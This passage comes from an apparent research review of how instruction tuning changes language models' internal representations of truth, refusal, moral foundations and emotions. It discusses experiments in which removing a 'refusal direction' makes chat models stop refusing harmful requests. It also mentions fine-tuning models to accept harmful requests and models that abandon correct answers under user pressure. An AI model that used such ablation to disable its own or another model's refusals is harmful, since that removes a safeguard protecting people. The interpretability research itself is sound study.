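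The maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama were almost the same, with correlations between 0.981 and 0.998 across seven datasets. For the SFT version, the correlations were between 0.979 and 0.998. One dataset consisted of facts taken from the SFT data, so the result also held for material used in tuning. Results for Mistral were similar, except on one dataset where the SFT model answered TRUE too often for the method to work.

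These correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Before comparing them, the team set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which removed differences among weakly involved locations. Even so, the largest difference at a single location was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is strong that the most important locations stayed the same, but weaker that the other locations did too.

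In patching experiments, activations from the base model almost always worked when transplanted into a tuned model, but activations from a tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that tuned models keep the base model's representations of facts and also develop new ones.

They tested truth more directly, by computing the difference in mean activation between true and false statements at layer 12 of 32 in Llama and using it as a probe. They built each probe from five datasets and tested it on a sixth. On the instruct model's activations, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than the instruct model's own. For statements about cities, the base probe reached 95.9% and the instruct probe 94.7%. In Mistral, the two probes never differed by more than 4.7 points, and the base probe scored higher where the difference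 was largest.

Adding or subtracting the direction also changed the model's answers. The team did this to make the model call false statements true and true ones false, and measured how far the answers moved towards complete reversal. On the cities dataset, the instruct model's own direction moved its answers 88% of the way, and the base model's direction moved them 90%. Across the six datasets, the effects of the two directions never differed by more than 4 percentage points in Llama or 2 in Mistral.

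The tuned model's later layers still respond to the base model's direction, which is better evidence of preservation than a high cosine similarity or CKA. It also suggests that tuning did not rotate the middle layers wholesale, since the base model's probe would then have failed. But the test used plain statements about cities, inventors and chemical elements, and a model could keep its representation of these while changing how it represents what people ought to do.

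Du and colleagues also investigated why base and tuned models differ in confidence. They examined "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that can make the output more or less certain without changing the order of the candidate words. Of the ten they identified in each model, eight to ten were the same before and after tuning, so the change in confidence must come mainly from something else.

### The refusal direction

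Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that adding one direction to a chat model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing that direction makes it stop refusing harmful ones. Du and colleagues computed this refusal direction for each of their models by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the SFT and instruct models.

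They then used each direction to steer the model it came from and the more heavily tuned ones. The table shows how often Llama's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests began with a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | Direction used | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | None | 99% | 1% |
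| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The instruct model's own refusal direction controls its refusals almost completely, and the base model's direction has very little effect on them. The SFT model's direction controls them fairly well. The SFT model had received no preference training, so the refusal direction can change without it. Someone who compared only the base and instruct models could easily have credited the change to RLHF.

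The SFT model fits this summary less well. It still refuses 79% of harmful requests after its own refusal direction is removed, so a single direction doesn't explain its refusals well. Adding the base model's direction makes it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues call this an abnormal case. They suggest that the SFT model was especially prone to refuse, and that later DPO training may have reduced this tendency in the instruct model. Their data can't test this because the two models were trained separately from the same base model, the SFT model by the Tülu project and the instruct model by Meta.

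Results in the other families were mixed. In Gemma, removing the base model's refusal direction lowered the instruct model's refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while removing the instruct model's own direction lowered them to zero. In Qwen, removing the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the instruct model's own. Du and colleagues conclude that the direction failed to transfer in Qwen as well. That is fair for adding the base direction, which made the model refuse 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for the instruct model's own direction, but not for removing it.

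### Same models, opposite headlines

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied the same Qwen and Gemma pairs in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They concluded that chat tuning mostly strengthens a refusal mechanism the base model already has. These base models and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

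Steering the base models with a refusal direction, either their own or the chat model's, made them refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Removing the direction from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated refusal. The chat model's direction therefore affected the later layers of the base models, even though they had no chat tuning.

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the papers mostly tested different kinds of transfer. Kissane and colleagues moved refusal directions from chat models into base models, while Du and colleagues moved them from base models into instruct models. A direction from a chat model, which refuses nearly every harmful request, contains a strong refusal signal, and the base model can respond to it. A direction from a base model that seldom refuses may contain little of that signal, so it fails even if both models would respond to a strong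 one. Successful transfer from chat to base therefore shows that the base model can already turn this signal into a refusal, but not that it normally produces the signal.

LLaMA 1 7B fits the strengthening account less well. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly. Steering it with its own refusal direction tended to produce what the team called "incompetent refusals", in which the model said it didn't understand or couldn't do the task. Removing the refusal direction did not stop refusals in the base model. In Vicuna, its chat version, removing the chat model's direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Later base models may have learned chat-style refusals from ChatGPT's answers in their training data, whereas LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT. The team also notes that LLaMA 1 was a weaker model, which could explain the difference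 instead.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests can reflect at least two things: whether the model represents the request as harmful, and whether it is about to refuse. In a base model that seldom refuses, the difference should mostly reflect the first, whereas in an instruct model it reflects both.

Suppose that recognising harm contributes a component of length 1 in both models, and that refusing contributes a component of length 6 at right angles to it. If the base model never refuses and the instruct model always does, the directions measured in the two models are (1, 0) and (1, 6). Their cosine is 1/√37, or about 0.16, even though both models represent harm in the same way. A low cosine could therefore arise because tuning added refusal, without changing how the model represents harm.

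In Du's Llama experiment, the base model refused 21% of harmful requests and the instruct model refused 98%. If both had used the same refusal component at full strength whenever they refused, the averages would be about (1, 1.3) and (1, 5.9), with a cosine of 0.88. On these simple assumptions, the rarity of base-model refusals can't by itself explain a very low cosine. The base model's refusals would also have to come from weaker or different activity at the tokens the team measured.

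There is direct evidence that tuned models represent harm and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Activations at the end of the prompt, after the chat template markers, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

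The team then asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from "no" to "yes". Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "no", even though it made the model refuse such requests. The team reports that it studied only instruct models, so the experiment shows that the two signals are distinct after tuning but does not show when either arose. In a related test, fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal judgement of harm, which suggests that tuning can change the response without changing the judgement.

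Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering test with less consistent results. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgements. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reversed 23% in a first run but none in a second run that used vectors of equal length and compared them with random directions.

Other work places harmfulness and refusal signals at different depths. In a multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless requests were most separable in the middle layers, though even there their averages were only 0.95 standard deviations apart. The activation change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 in an early layer to 81.7 in a late one. Some of that growth may only reflect that activations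 generally get larger with depth. Comparing base and instruct models only at the upper layers would mostly pick up the refusal signal. *HARC* (2026) also reports that harmfulness and refusal are separable in aligned models, and proposes a fine-tuning method that ties them together.

It is harder to establish whether models can already judge harm before tuning. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that simple classifiers could tell harmful from normal inputs with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers, and attributed this ability to pretraining. But differences in vocabulary could be enough for such a classifier to tell the inputs apart.

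Reblitz-Richardson made the most careful before-and-after measurement of a refusal direction, using OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from pretraining and each later stage. At layer 16 of 32, the difference between the base model's representations of harmful and harmless requests had a cosine of 0.155 with the instruct model's refusal direction. For random directions with a realistic spread, 95% of cosines were below 0.070, so the base model had a weak forerunner of the later direction. Repeating the calculation on halves of the data gave nearly the same directions, so noise does not explain the low cosine.

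Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the forerunner converged on its final direction, but its cosine with the tuned model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely built the refusal direction from scratch. The low cosine supports this for OLMo-3, but by the arithmetic above it would also be low if post-training had added a strong refusal signal to an unchanged representation of harm.

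A new refusal direction could still depend on representations of harm or morality that existed before tuning, and models seem to differ in which ones matter. Reblitz-Richardson transplanted parts of the activations between matched harmful and harmless requests. In OLMo-3, the part that signals harm accounted for about as much of the effect on refusal as a much broader set of moral directions did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the broader set accounted for 85% of the full effect, compared with 59% for harm alone. The OLMo-3 result is weak evidence for a general account of what refusal depends on, because it comes from 42 pairs of requests and the model refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests on the study's severity scale.

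### What a released pair cannot separate

The chat template affects almost every comparison of refusal. Du and colleagues gave each tuned model its official template and wrote simpler ones for the base models. For Llama, they also took the three refusal directions at different token positions, choosing whichever worked best in each model. The low cosine similarities between these directions therefore reflect differences in prompt and position as well as weights. Kissane and colleagues had to adapt the template too, because the Gemma base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense when given the official one.

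Directions are hard to compare at the last template token before the answer. In the four instruct models that Reblitz-Richardson studied, activations at this token varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. At ordinary words, the figure was more than 33 in the three models measured. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson also compared known moral directions with one another at this token in OLMo-3. They overlapped by 0.40 to 0.47, less than the 0.557 that random directions could reach. The test therefore couldn't distinguish related moral directions from random ones, so it can't show that refusal is unrelated to them.

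Testing both models on both plain text and the chat template would help. If their directions agree on plain text and differ only with the template, tuning has changed how the model behaves as an assistant and may have left its general representations unchanged. Du's truth experiment used the same plain statements throughout, which avoided most of this problem and may be one reason its results were much more consistent than those for refusal.

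It is also unclear how much a released base model differs from an assistant. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that the training data of Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the study, included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Either practice could make a base model more likely to refuse and so shrink the measured effect of tuning. But these practices can't fully explain why base models refuse. In a check reported in the same discussion, Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and 100% with a prompt that described a helpful assistant.

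Mid-training makes the distinction between base and instruct models even less clear. The mixture that Runwal and colleagues used contained real conversations with GPT-4 and instruction data from the Tülu project. If a developer releases the checkpoint from before such a stage as the base model, the measured gap includes mid-training. If the developer releases the later checkpoint instead, the base model has already learned from assistant conversations. The amount of training between the base and instruct models may therefore differ considerably from one pair to another.

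Comparing a model such as Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, because there is no checkpoint between the two stages. Where checkpoints exist, the stages can have different effects. G. and Lindsey found that the base version of OLMo-3 32B was about equally certain on its own text and on another model's. After SFT, the model was more certain on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. After DPO, this difference appeared in every format they tried.

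Finally, matching stock phrases is a poor way to detect refusal in a base model. Du's list includes openings such as "I don't" and "I am not", which a base model can easily produce without refusing. A base model can also refuse in words that are not on the list, and Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some refusals this way. Researchers usually choose a direction by how well it changes the score based on these phrases, so an unreliable score can lead to a poor choice. If the base model's direction then fails in the instruct model, it is hard to know whether tuning replaced the old representation or the researchers never isolated it.

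## Base and instruct models compared: moral and emotional content

Truth and refusal are related to values but are not values themselves. In 2026 several researchers compared how base and instruct models represent moral and emotional content, which is the closest that released pairs come to a direct test of the claim about values. They found that base models already distinguish moral foundations and emotions, and that tuning usually changes the arrangement of these representations only slightly. The larger changes they report run in opposite directions in different model families, and several may result from the measurement method.

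### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models with their instruct versions: Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 at three sizes and Qwen3-30B. They began with one-sentence vignettes, each describing someone violating one of five moral foundations. In one care vignette, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. The team used GPT-5 mini to expand an existing psychological set to about 200 vignettes per foundation, and experts reviewed the results. A sixth group described breaches of social convention, which are odd but not immoral.

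For each model and layer, the team took the activation at the last token of each vignette. They subtracted the average for the convention group from the average for each foundation, which gave five directions per layer. To test the directions on ordinary writing, they ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They then projected each post's activation onto a direction to get one score per post. If the care direction represents care, posts about care should score higher than the comparison posts.

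The team measured the gap between the two groups of scores with a standardised Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution, divided by the spread within the groups so that different models can be compared. For two bell curves of equal width, it equals the separability in the earlier two-dimensional example, where it was 4.

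In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and moral foundation showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training selectively rewires it.

However, the signal is weak on these posts. If the scores are bell-shaped, the best cut-off sorts about 64% of posts correctly at a separability of 0.71 and about 53% at 0.16, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on the Reddit posts would probably do better. Each figure also comes from the layer with the largest separation, among the layers where the moral posts scored higher. Even a random direction could reach a positive value when the layer is chosen this way, so the lowest figures mean little without a random direction for comparison.

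The vignettes also differ in length and tone. Those about loyalty averaged 14.7 words and those about convention 11.9, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. Vignettes about authority were more negative in tone than those about convention by about one standard deviation. Yu and colleagues correctly point out that the five foundations don't share a single negative tone, but each foundation's direction could still reflect a cue specific to that foundation, such as length or tone.

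The paper describes its comparison posts variously as posts without the label, non-moral posts and social-norm posts. The choice of comparison posts also matters, because if they are non-moral, a "loyalty" direction could succeed simply by detecting moral talk of any kind.

### How tuning changed the moral directions

The results differed across the three clearest cases. The steering slope in the table is the change in a questionnaire rating for a given shift in the model's activations along a moral direction. The last column gives the layer at which the team steered each model when checking that steering left its general abilities intact.

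| Pair | Change in separability after tuning | Steering slope, base → instruct | Steering layer, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care rises by 0.35 | 0.41 → 1.42 | 14 → 14 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity rises by 0.25 | 0.13 → 2.62 | 31 → 11 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five foundations fall, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Falls by a factor of about 2 to 4 | 18 → 3 of 28 |

In Llama-3.1-70B no foundation changed by more than 0.14. The larger Qwen models changed mildly, mostly downwards.

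To compute the changes in separability, Yu and colleagues found the layer where the base model best separated each moral foundation and measured the instruct model at that same layer. If they had used each model's own best layer, a difference between the models could have come from measuring them at different depths.

The rule also favours the base model. Suppose the true separability is 0.40 at eight layers in both models, and each measurement has an independent error of about 0.05. The highest of the eight base readings will average about 0.47, because the rule selects the layer with the largest upward error. The instruct model's reading at that layer will still average 0.40, so tuning will seem to have reduced separability by 0.07 when it changed nothing. A signal that tuning moved to another layer would also look like a loss.

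The evidence for increases in Llama and Mistral is therefore stronger than the evidence for decreases in Qwen, but the bias is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 0.34. Both models were given the same posts, so they share much of the sampling error, and the Qwen2.5 instruct models also tended to have lower or similar peaks when the team looked across all layers. Two other measures of separation agreed on the direction of change in 34 and 30 of the 35 cases. These comparisons test whether the results depend on the choice of measure, but not whether they depend on the choice of vignettes or posts.

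The directions were also computed separately for each model, so these figures can't show whether a direction rotated, as it did in the two-dimensional example. Separability therefore doesn't justify calling the changes "rewiring". A better test would be to apply the base model's moral directions to the instruct model, as Du and colleagues did with truth.

Yu and colleagues also counted reversals, meaning layers at which the median moral post scored below the median comparison post. After tuning, the share of reversed layers fell from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B (from about 53 to about 6 of 160 combinations of layer and foundation) and from 25% to 3% in the 70B version. This is one of the more consistent effects of tuning in the study because it appears at both sizes.

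The count of reversals ignores their size, and when two groups barely differ, the sign of the difference is close to random. Loyalty scores in the base 8B model hovered around zero in the late layers, so the drop in reversals after tuning may mean that a weak signal became slightly stronger, not that the base model represented loyalty with the wrong sign.

### Steering on a moral questionnaire

For the steering test, the team gave each model items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and added a foundation's direction to the activation at the last token of the prompt. The added vector was at most 20% of the usual length of the residual stream vector. They calculated the expected rating from the model's probabilities for the options 1 to 5. Based on the slopes in the table, steering at full strength raises this rating by about 0.08 points in the Llama base model and 0.28 in its instruct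 version.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost in proportion to the push. A smooth network responds almost linearly to any small enough push, and the team chose the layer with the strongest response in the expected direction, so even a random direction might pass the same test at some layer. The size of the response therefore matters more than how linear it is.

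The fall in Qwen2.5-7B is hard to interpret because the steering layer also changed, from 18 to 3. Yu and colleagues note that slopes expressed relative to the length of the residual stream are larger in deeper layers, where that length is greater. Moving to a shallower layer could therefore lower the slope by itself. The increases are again better supported than the decrease, because Mistral's slope rose even though its steering layer also became shallower, and Llama's layer stayed the same.

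Steering may also change a tuned model's ratings less because the model already gives one answer a high probability. Suppose a model is evenly split between ratings of 4 and 5, and steering along the moral direction multiplies the odds of 5 by e, about 2.7. The expected rating rises by 0.23. If the model already gives 5 a probability of 99%, the same steering raises the expected rating by only 0.006, even though the odds change by the same factor.

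Steering from authority towards care made all three Qwen2.5 base models describe themselves as more politically liberal, with slopes between −0.59 and −0.68. In the three instruct models, the slope was zero to three decimal places. Yu and colleagues attribute the weak political results partly to RLHF suppressing explicit political self-description. If RLHF taught the models a fixed answer to the question about political views, it may have changed what they report about themselves without necessarily changing how they represent care or authority.

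### Where moral signals peak

The depth at which moral content peaks depends on the measure, even within one model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separation between moral and comparison posts emerged mainly in the last few of the 32 layers. Steering for the ability check used layer 14. The moral directions aligned most closely at layer 15 with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into parts from a learned dictionary. Moral content may thus be easiest to read near the output but easiest to influence in the middle. This fits the general tendency of separability to rise with depth, and is another reason not to assume that a model makes its judgements at the layer where a probe works best.

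Alignment with the dictionary features peaked at layer 19 in the Llama base model and layer 15 in the instruct model. This difference doesn't establish that tuning moved moral concepts to an earlier layer. The dictionaries covered only every fourth layer, so this is the smallest shift the team could have observed, and the two models' dictionaries were trained on different data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a different profile, with high alignment at layer 3 of 28, a dip in the middle and a peak at layer 23.

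The foundations' relative positions changed less than these peaks might suggest. In all 14 models, base and instruct alike, loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory groups fairness with care. Sanctity was distant from the other foundations, also in 12 models. Most of this arrangement therefore predates tuning. In three instruct models, fairness, loyalty and authority were especially close together. Yu and colleagues link this to training that rewards compliance, but they did not test the link experimentally.

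The arrangement of moral foundations also depends on the method. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained a separate probe for each foundation in base OLMo models and compared the probes' directions. The average cosine between two foundations was 0.26, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the foundations were distinct but shared a common component. This pattern formed early in pretraining, before the probes reached their full accuracy. Care and sanctity were the most consistent pairing, although they were the two foundations most clearly separated in Yu's models. The two studies used different models, texts and definitions of distance, so neither arrangement is a safe baseline for judging what tuning changed.

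### Emotion in Claude and Gemma 2

Emotion relates to values mainly through valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion feels. Valence is a basic form of evaluation, but not a moral one, since revenge can feel pleasant and remorse unpleasant.

Much of the recent work follows a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They extracted a vector for each of 171 emotions from the model's activations on 205,200 short stories. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had received no assistant training. In both models, the direction along which the emotion vectors varied most correlated with human ratings of valence, at 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. Each direction accounted for about 27% of the variance.

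Sofroniew's team also compared Claude before and after post-training, measuring both versions with the same set of emotion vectors. Post-training changed the measurements more in the middle-to-late layers than in the early ones, and the pattern of changes in the early layers was largely unrelated to the pattern in the late ones. This is some of the best evidence that tuning affects emotional content in the upper layers of a large commercial model, though the comparison covers all of post-training, not preference tuning alone.

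Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. All six models read the same stories as plain text, without a chat template, and Hollowell measured both versions of each size at the same layer, about two-thirds of the way up. The table gives correlations with human ratings of 45 emotions. Arousal is how agitated or calm an emotion is.

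| Gemma 2 size | Valence, base | Valence, instruct | Arousal, base | Arousal, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9B | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27B | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

After tuning, the valence correlation rose slightly at every model size and the arousal correlation fell. Hollowell had decided in advance to count only differences of at least 0.15, and none were that large. This threshold was stricter than necessary because it was set as if the correlations before and after tuning came from different sets of emotions. A later analysis that allowed for the overlap found that the average change was consistently positive for valence (0.056) and consistently negative for arousal (−0.083). Tuning therefore seems to have had a small but real effect on the main axes.

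Part of the valence axis exists before the model has computed anything. Hollowell built a second set of emotion vectors from the embedding table, the fixed list of vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. These vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51. Word counts alone were also enough to match most emotions between two separate sets of stories. If much of the geometry comes from vocabulary, we should expect tuning to preserve it, and its preservation is little evidence about whether the model's attitudes changed.

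At each layer, Hollowell compared the base model's table of similarities between emotions with the instruct model's. The mismatch, one minus the correlation between the two tables, grew with depth at every model size, as in Claude, but in the last third of the layers it was still only about 0.007 for the 2B and 9B models and 0.021 for the 27B model. At 27B, the late rise came entirely from the last two of 46 layers, where the arrangement of emotions shifted in the base model but barely changed in the instruct model. A late gap between a base and an instruct model can therefore come from a peculiarity of the base model's final layers rather than a new structure in the instruct model.

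Individual emotions moved by different amounts. Regretful, guilty and remorseful were among the 13 most displaced of the 171 emotions at every model size. Hollowell tested whether tuning has a particular effect on moral emotions, as these rankings might suggest, and detected no such effect, but the test included only seven moral emotions and could have missed a large effect.

On neutral dialogues, the activations of the 27B Gemma instruct model pointed less towards guilt and nostalgia than the base model's, and more towards emotions such as resignation, docility and indifference. This pattern correlated at only 0.23 and 0.17 with the patterns in the two smaller Gemma models, and at most weakly with the changes in Claude, so it may not reflect a temperament that assistants share.

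### Opposite changes in Llama and Gemma

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested whether models recognise emotion in texts that contain no emotion words. One text describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn across from it. Probes distinguished emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly in all six models tested, base and instruct, usually within the first third of the layers. They were nearly as good at identifying which of eight emotions a text conveyed. In Llama-3-8B their score was 0.988 for the base model and 0.981 for the instruct model, where 1 is perfect. Since the probes worked on base models, neither ability required tuning.

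Keeman then used silhouette scores to measure how the activations grouped. A silhouette score compares a text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Keeman calculated one score for grouping by emotion and another for grouping by whether the text contained emotion words.

| Pair | By emotion, base → instruct | By type of text, base → instruct | Layer measured, base → instruct |
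|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 | 18 → 32 of 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 | 33 → 22 of 42 |

After tuning, Llama grouped texts more by emotion and Gemma grouped them less. Keeman suggests that the effect of alignment training may depend on the model family. The layers listed in the last column suggest a simpler explanation. Keeman measured each model at the layer where its emotion probe scored highest, and in both pairs the deeper layer grouped texts more by emotion. If grouping by emotion increases with depth, the choice of layer could have produced both results without any effect of tuning. That choice was also close to arbitrary, because the probes' best scores were nearly perfect in all of these models.

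The prompt may also have favoured the Llama instruct model at layer 32. Keeman put each text in a prompt for an emotion label and read the activation just before the model's answer. In the last layer, that activation largely reflects the word the model is about to produce, so two texts about grief would look alike simply because both lead to the same label. All the silhouette scores are also low, and none of Keeman's 48 tests of whether emotions cluster across different topics remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

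Hollowell's results for the same Gemma-2-9B pair support this reading. Hollowell used 1,200 stories per emotion instead of about 20 texts, measured both models at layer 28 of 42, and found that tuning barely changed how emotions group into families. On average, 74.8% of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own family in the base model and 75.8% in the instruct model. The two studies define grouping differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but Hollowell's is the better controlled test of what tuning does.

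### A small model that changed a great deal

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each version, Jeong calculated the similarity between every pair of 21 emotions, then correlated the base and instruct results. The correlation was between 0.918 and 0.985 for five of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but only 0.190 for Gemma-3 1B. Jeong proposes that RLHF mainly restructures representations that pretraining has left poorly organised.

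The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single model, and Jeong presents it as a hypothesis. The low correlation between the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3 1B may also be weak evidence about tuning, because the base version's emotion table may be mostly noise. That table correlated at only about 0.2 with the table of every other model in the study. The base version's activations on unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.997, so almost all of them pointed the same way.

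The reported move of the best layer, from 9 to 15 of 26, has a similar weakness. From about layer 12 onwards, the base model's activations became numerically unstable in the 16-bit format Jeong used and the calculation returned no valid numbers, so layer 15 could not have been selected as the base model's best layer. Repeating the measurement in a more precise format would show how much of the change remains.

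Jeong also measured how much the results change when only the method changes. In two instruct models, changing several technical choices together, such as the number of prompts and the token position, reduced the correlation between two emotion tables from the same model to 0.02 or 0.03. Changing only the numerical precision gave correlations of 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Jeong kept the method fixed, the base and instruct versions of these models correlated at 0.985 and 0.950. The precision and technical tests extracted emotions from text the models generated, which is less stable than extracting them from fixed passages, so their figures are not directly comparable with the base-instruct correlations. Still, changing the method can produce a much larger difference than the one between a base model and its instruct version.

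### Are the family differences real?

Llama seems to gain structure from tuning in both Yu's and Keeman's studies, but these results may not support a general finding about Llama. Keeman's result may come from the choice of layer, and in Jeong's study both Llama models kept emotion tables close to those of their base versions, with correlations of 0.918 and 0.950. In Yu's study, care did not rise as much in the 70B model as in Llama-3.1-8B. Reversals fell at both sizes, so that change is more likely to be a real effect of Meta's post-training.

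The decline in Qwen2.5-7B is large and covers all five foundations, so it is probably not just noise. It could result from how Qwen's developers tuned the model or from the input format. Yu and colleagues gave the instruct model Reddit posts as raw text, without the chat template it was tuned to use, and the moral signal might be stronger with the template.

Differences between base and instruct models were mostly small when researchers used many examples and the same text and layer for both models, as in Hollowell's study. Large differences tend to occur where the layer changed, the signal was weak or the numbers were unstable. Llama's reversals and Qwen's decline are still worth explaining, and a natural next step would be to repeat the measurements with new vignettes and posts.

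### Representing values and holding them

A model can represent cruelty without favouring or opposing it. To predict the next word in a novel, a base model has to represent the thoughts of both the villain and the victim, and a content filter has to detect abuse to remove it. A direction that separates posts about care from other posts therefore shows that the model represents the subject, but not that it gives care any weight in its decisions. Yu's directions come from contrasting moral violations with breaches of convention, so they don't run from good to bad.

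Hollowell's emotion vectors come from stories about characters who feel something, and Hollowell states that the study does not show whether Gemma uses these representations when it generates text. The argument that Claude has what Sofroniew's team calls "functional emotions" depends more on steering experiments, in which adding emotion vectors could cause misaligned behaviour, than on how the vectors are arranged.

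Steering a model while it answers a questionnaire comes closer to testing what it values. In their main test, Yu and colleagues steered along a moral foundation's direction and measured how the ratings for that same foundation changed, but a direction that raised every rating would also have passed. In a more demanding follow-up, they steered from authority towards care and scored a different questionnaire, about general human values, after subtracting each model's average rating.

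The ratings moved as theory predicts in 76% of cases, for example towards benevolence and away from conformity. This is decent evidence that the direction carries some evaluative meaning beyond the topic of care. Tuning again had mixed effects: the number of value scales that moved in the predicted direction rose from none to all six in Mistral-7B, but fell from six to three in Qwen2.5-32B.

Moral dilemmas show the difference between representing values and holding them more clearly. In one example from *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. Probes on a base model recognised such dilemmas with 94.2% average accuracy, and each dilemma's direction was partly a combination of the directions for the two moral foundations in conflict. The paper concludes that the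 model represents moral tension, not a verdict. But the probes' task was to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they could hardly have found a verdict. Finding out which side a model favours requires probes trained on its own choices.

Models can also behave very differently while representing emotions similarly. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up its correct answer in 80% of Jeong's scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B in 20%. Their emotion tables nevertheless correlated at 0.81, about as highly as those of any two mature models in the study, so comparing how they arrange emotions would not have revealed the cause of this difference.

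## Evidence from shared feature dictionaries and transplanted activations

In the comparisons of moral and emotional content, researchers first chose which directions to measure. Two other methods depend less on that choice. A feature dictionary splits the activations of both models into thousands of components, so researchers can look for components that only the tuned model uses. A transplant moves activations from one model into the other to test whether the behaviour moves with them. Using dictionaries, researchers have found features for refusal and conversation that appear after chat tuning, many of them tied to the markers of the chat template. A 2026 study found that the effects of tuning depend on changes at many depths. A smaller transplant study attributes preference alignment to a single middle layer, but its method can't isolate a layer.

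### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x) · d₁ + f₂(x) · d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on text x, and b is a constant. The SAE is trained to match the original vector while keeping most features at zero. Because only a few features are active at once, a person can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

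Two SAEs trained separately on a base model and a chat model would produce two unrelated lists of features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both. Each feature has a single activation f(x), computed from both models, but two directions, d_base and d_chat, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If only the chat model uses a feature, training should shrink d_base towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examine the usual test for this, which compares the lengths (norms) of the two directions:

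Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

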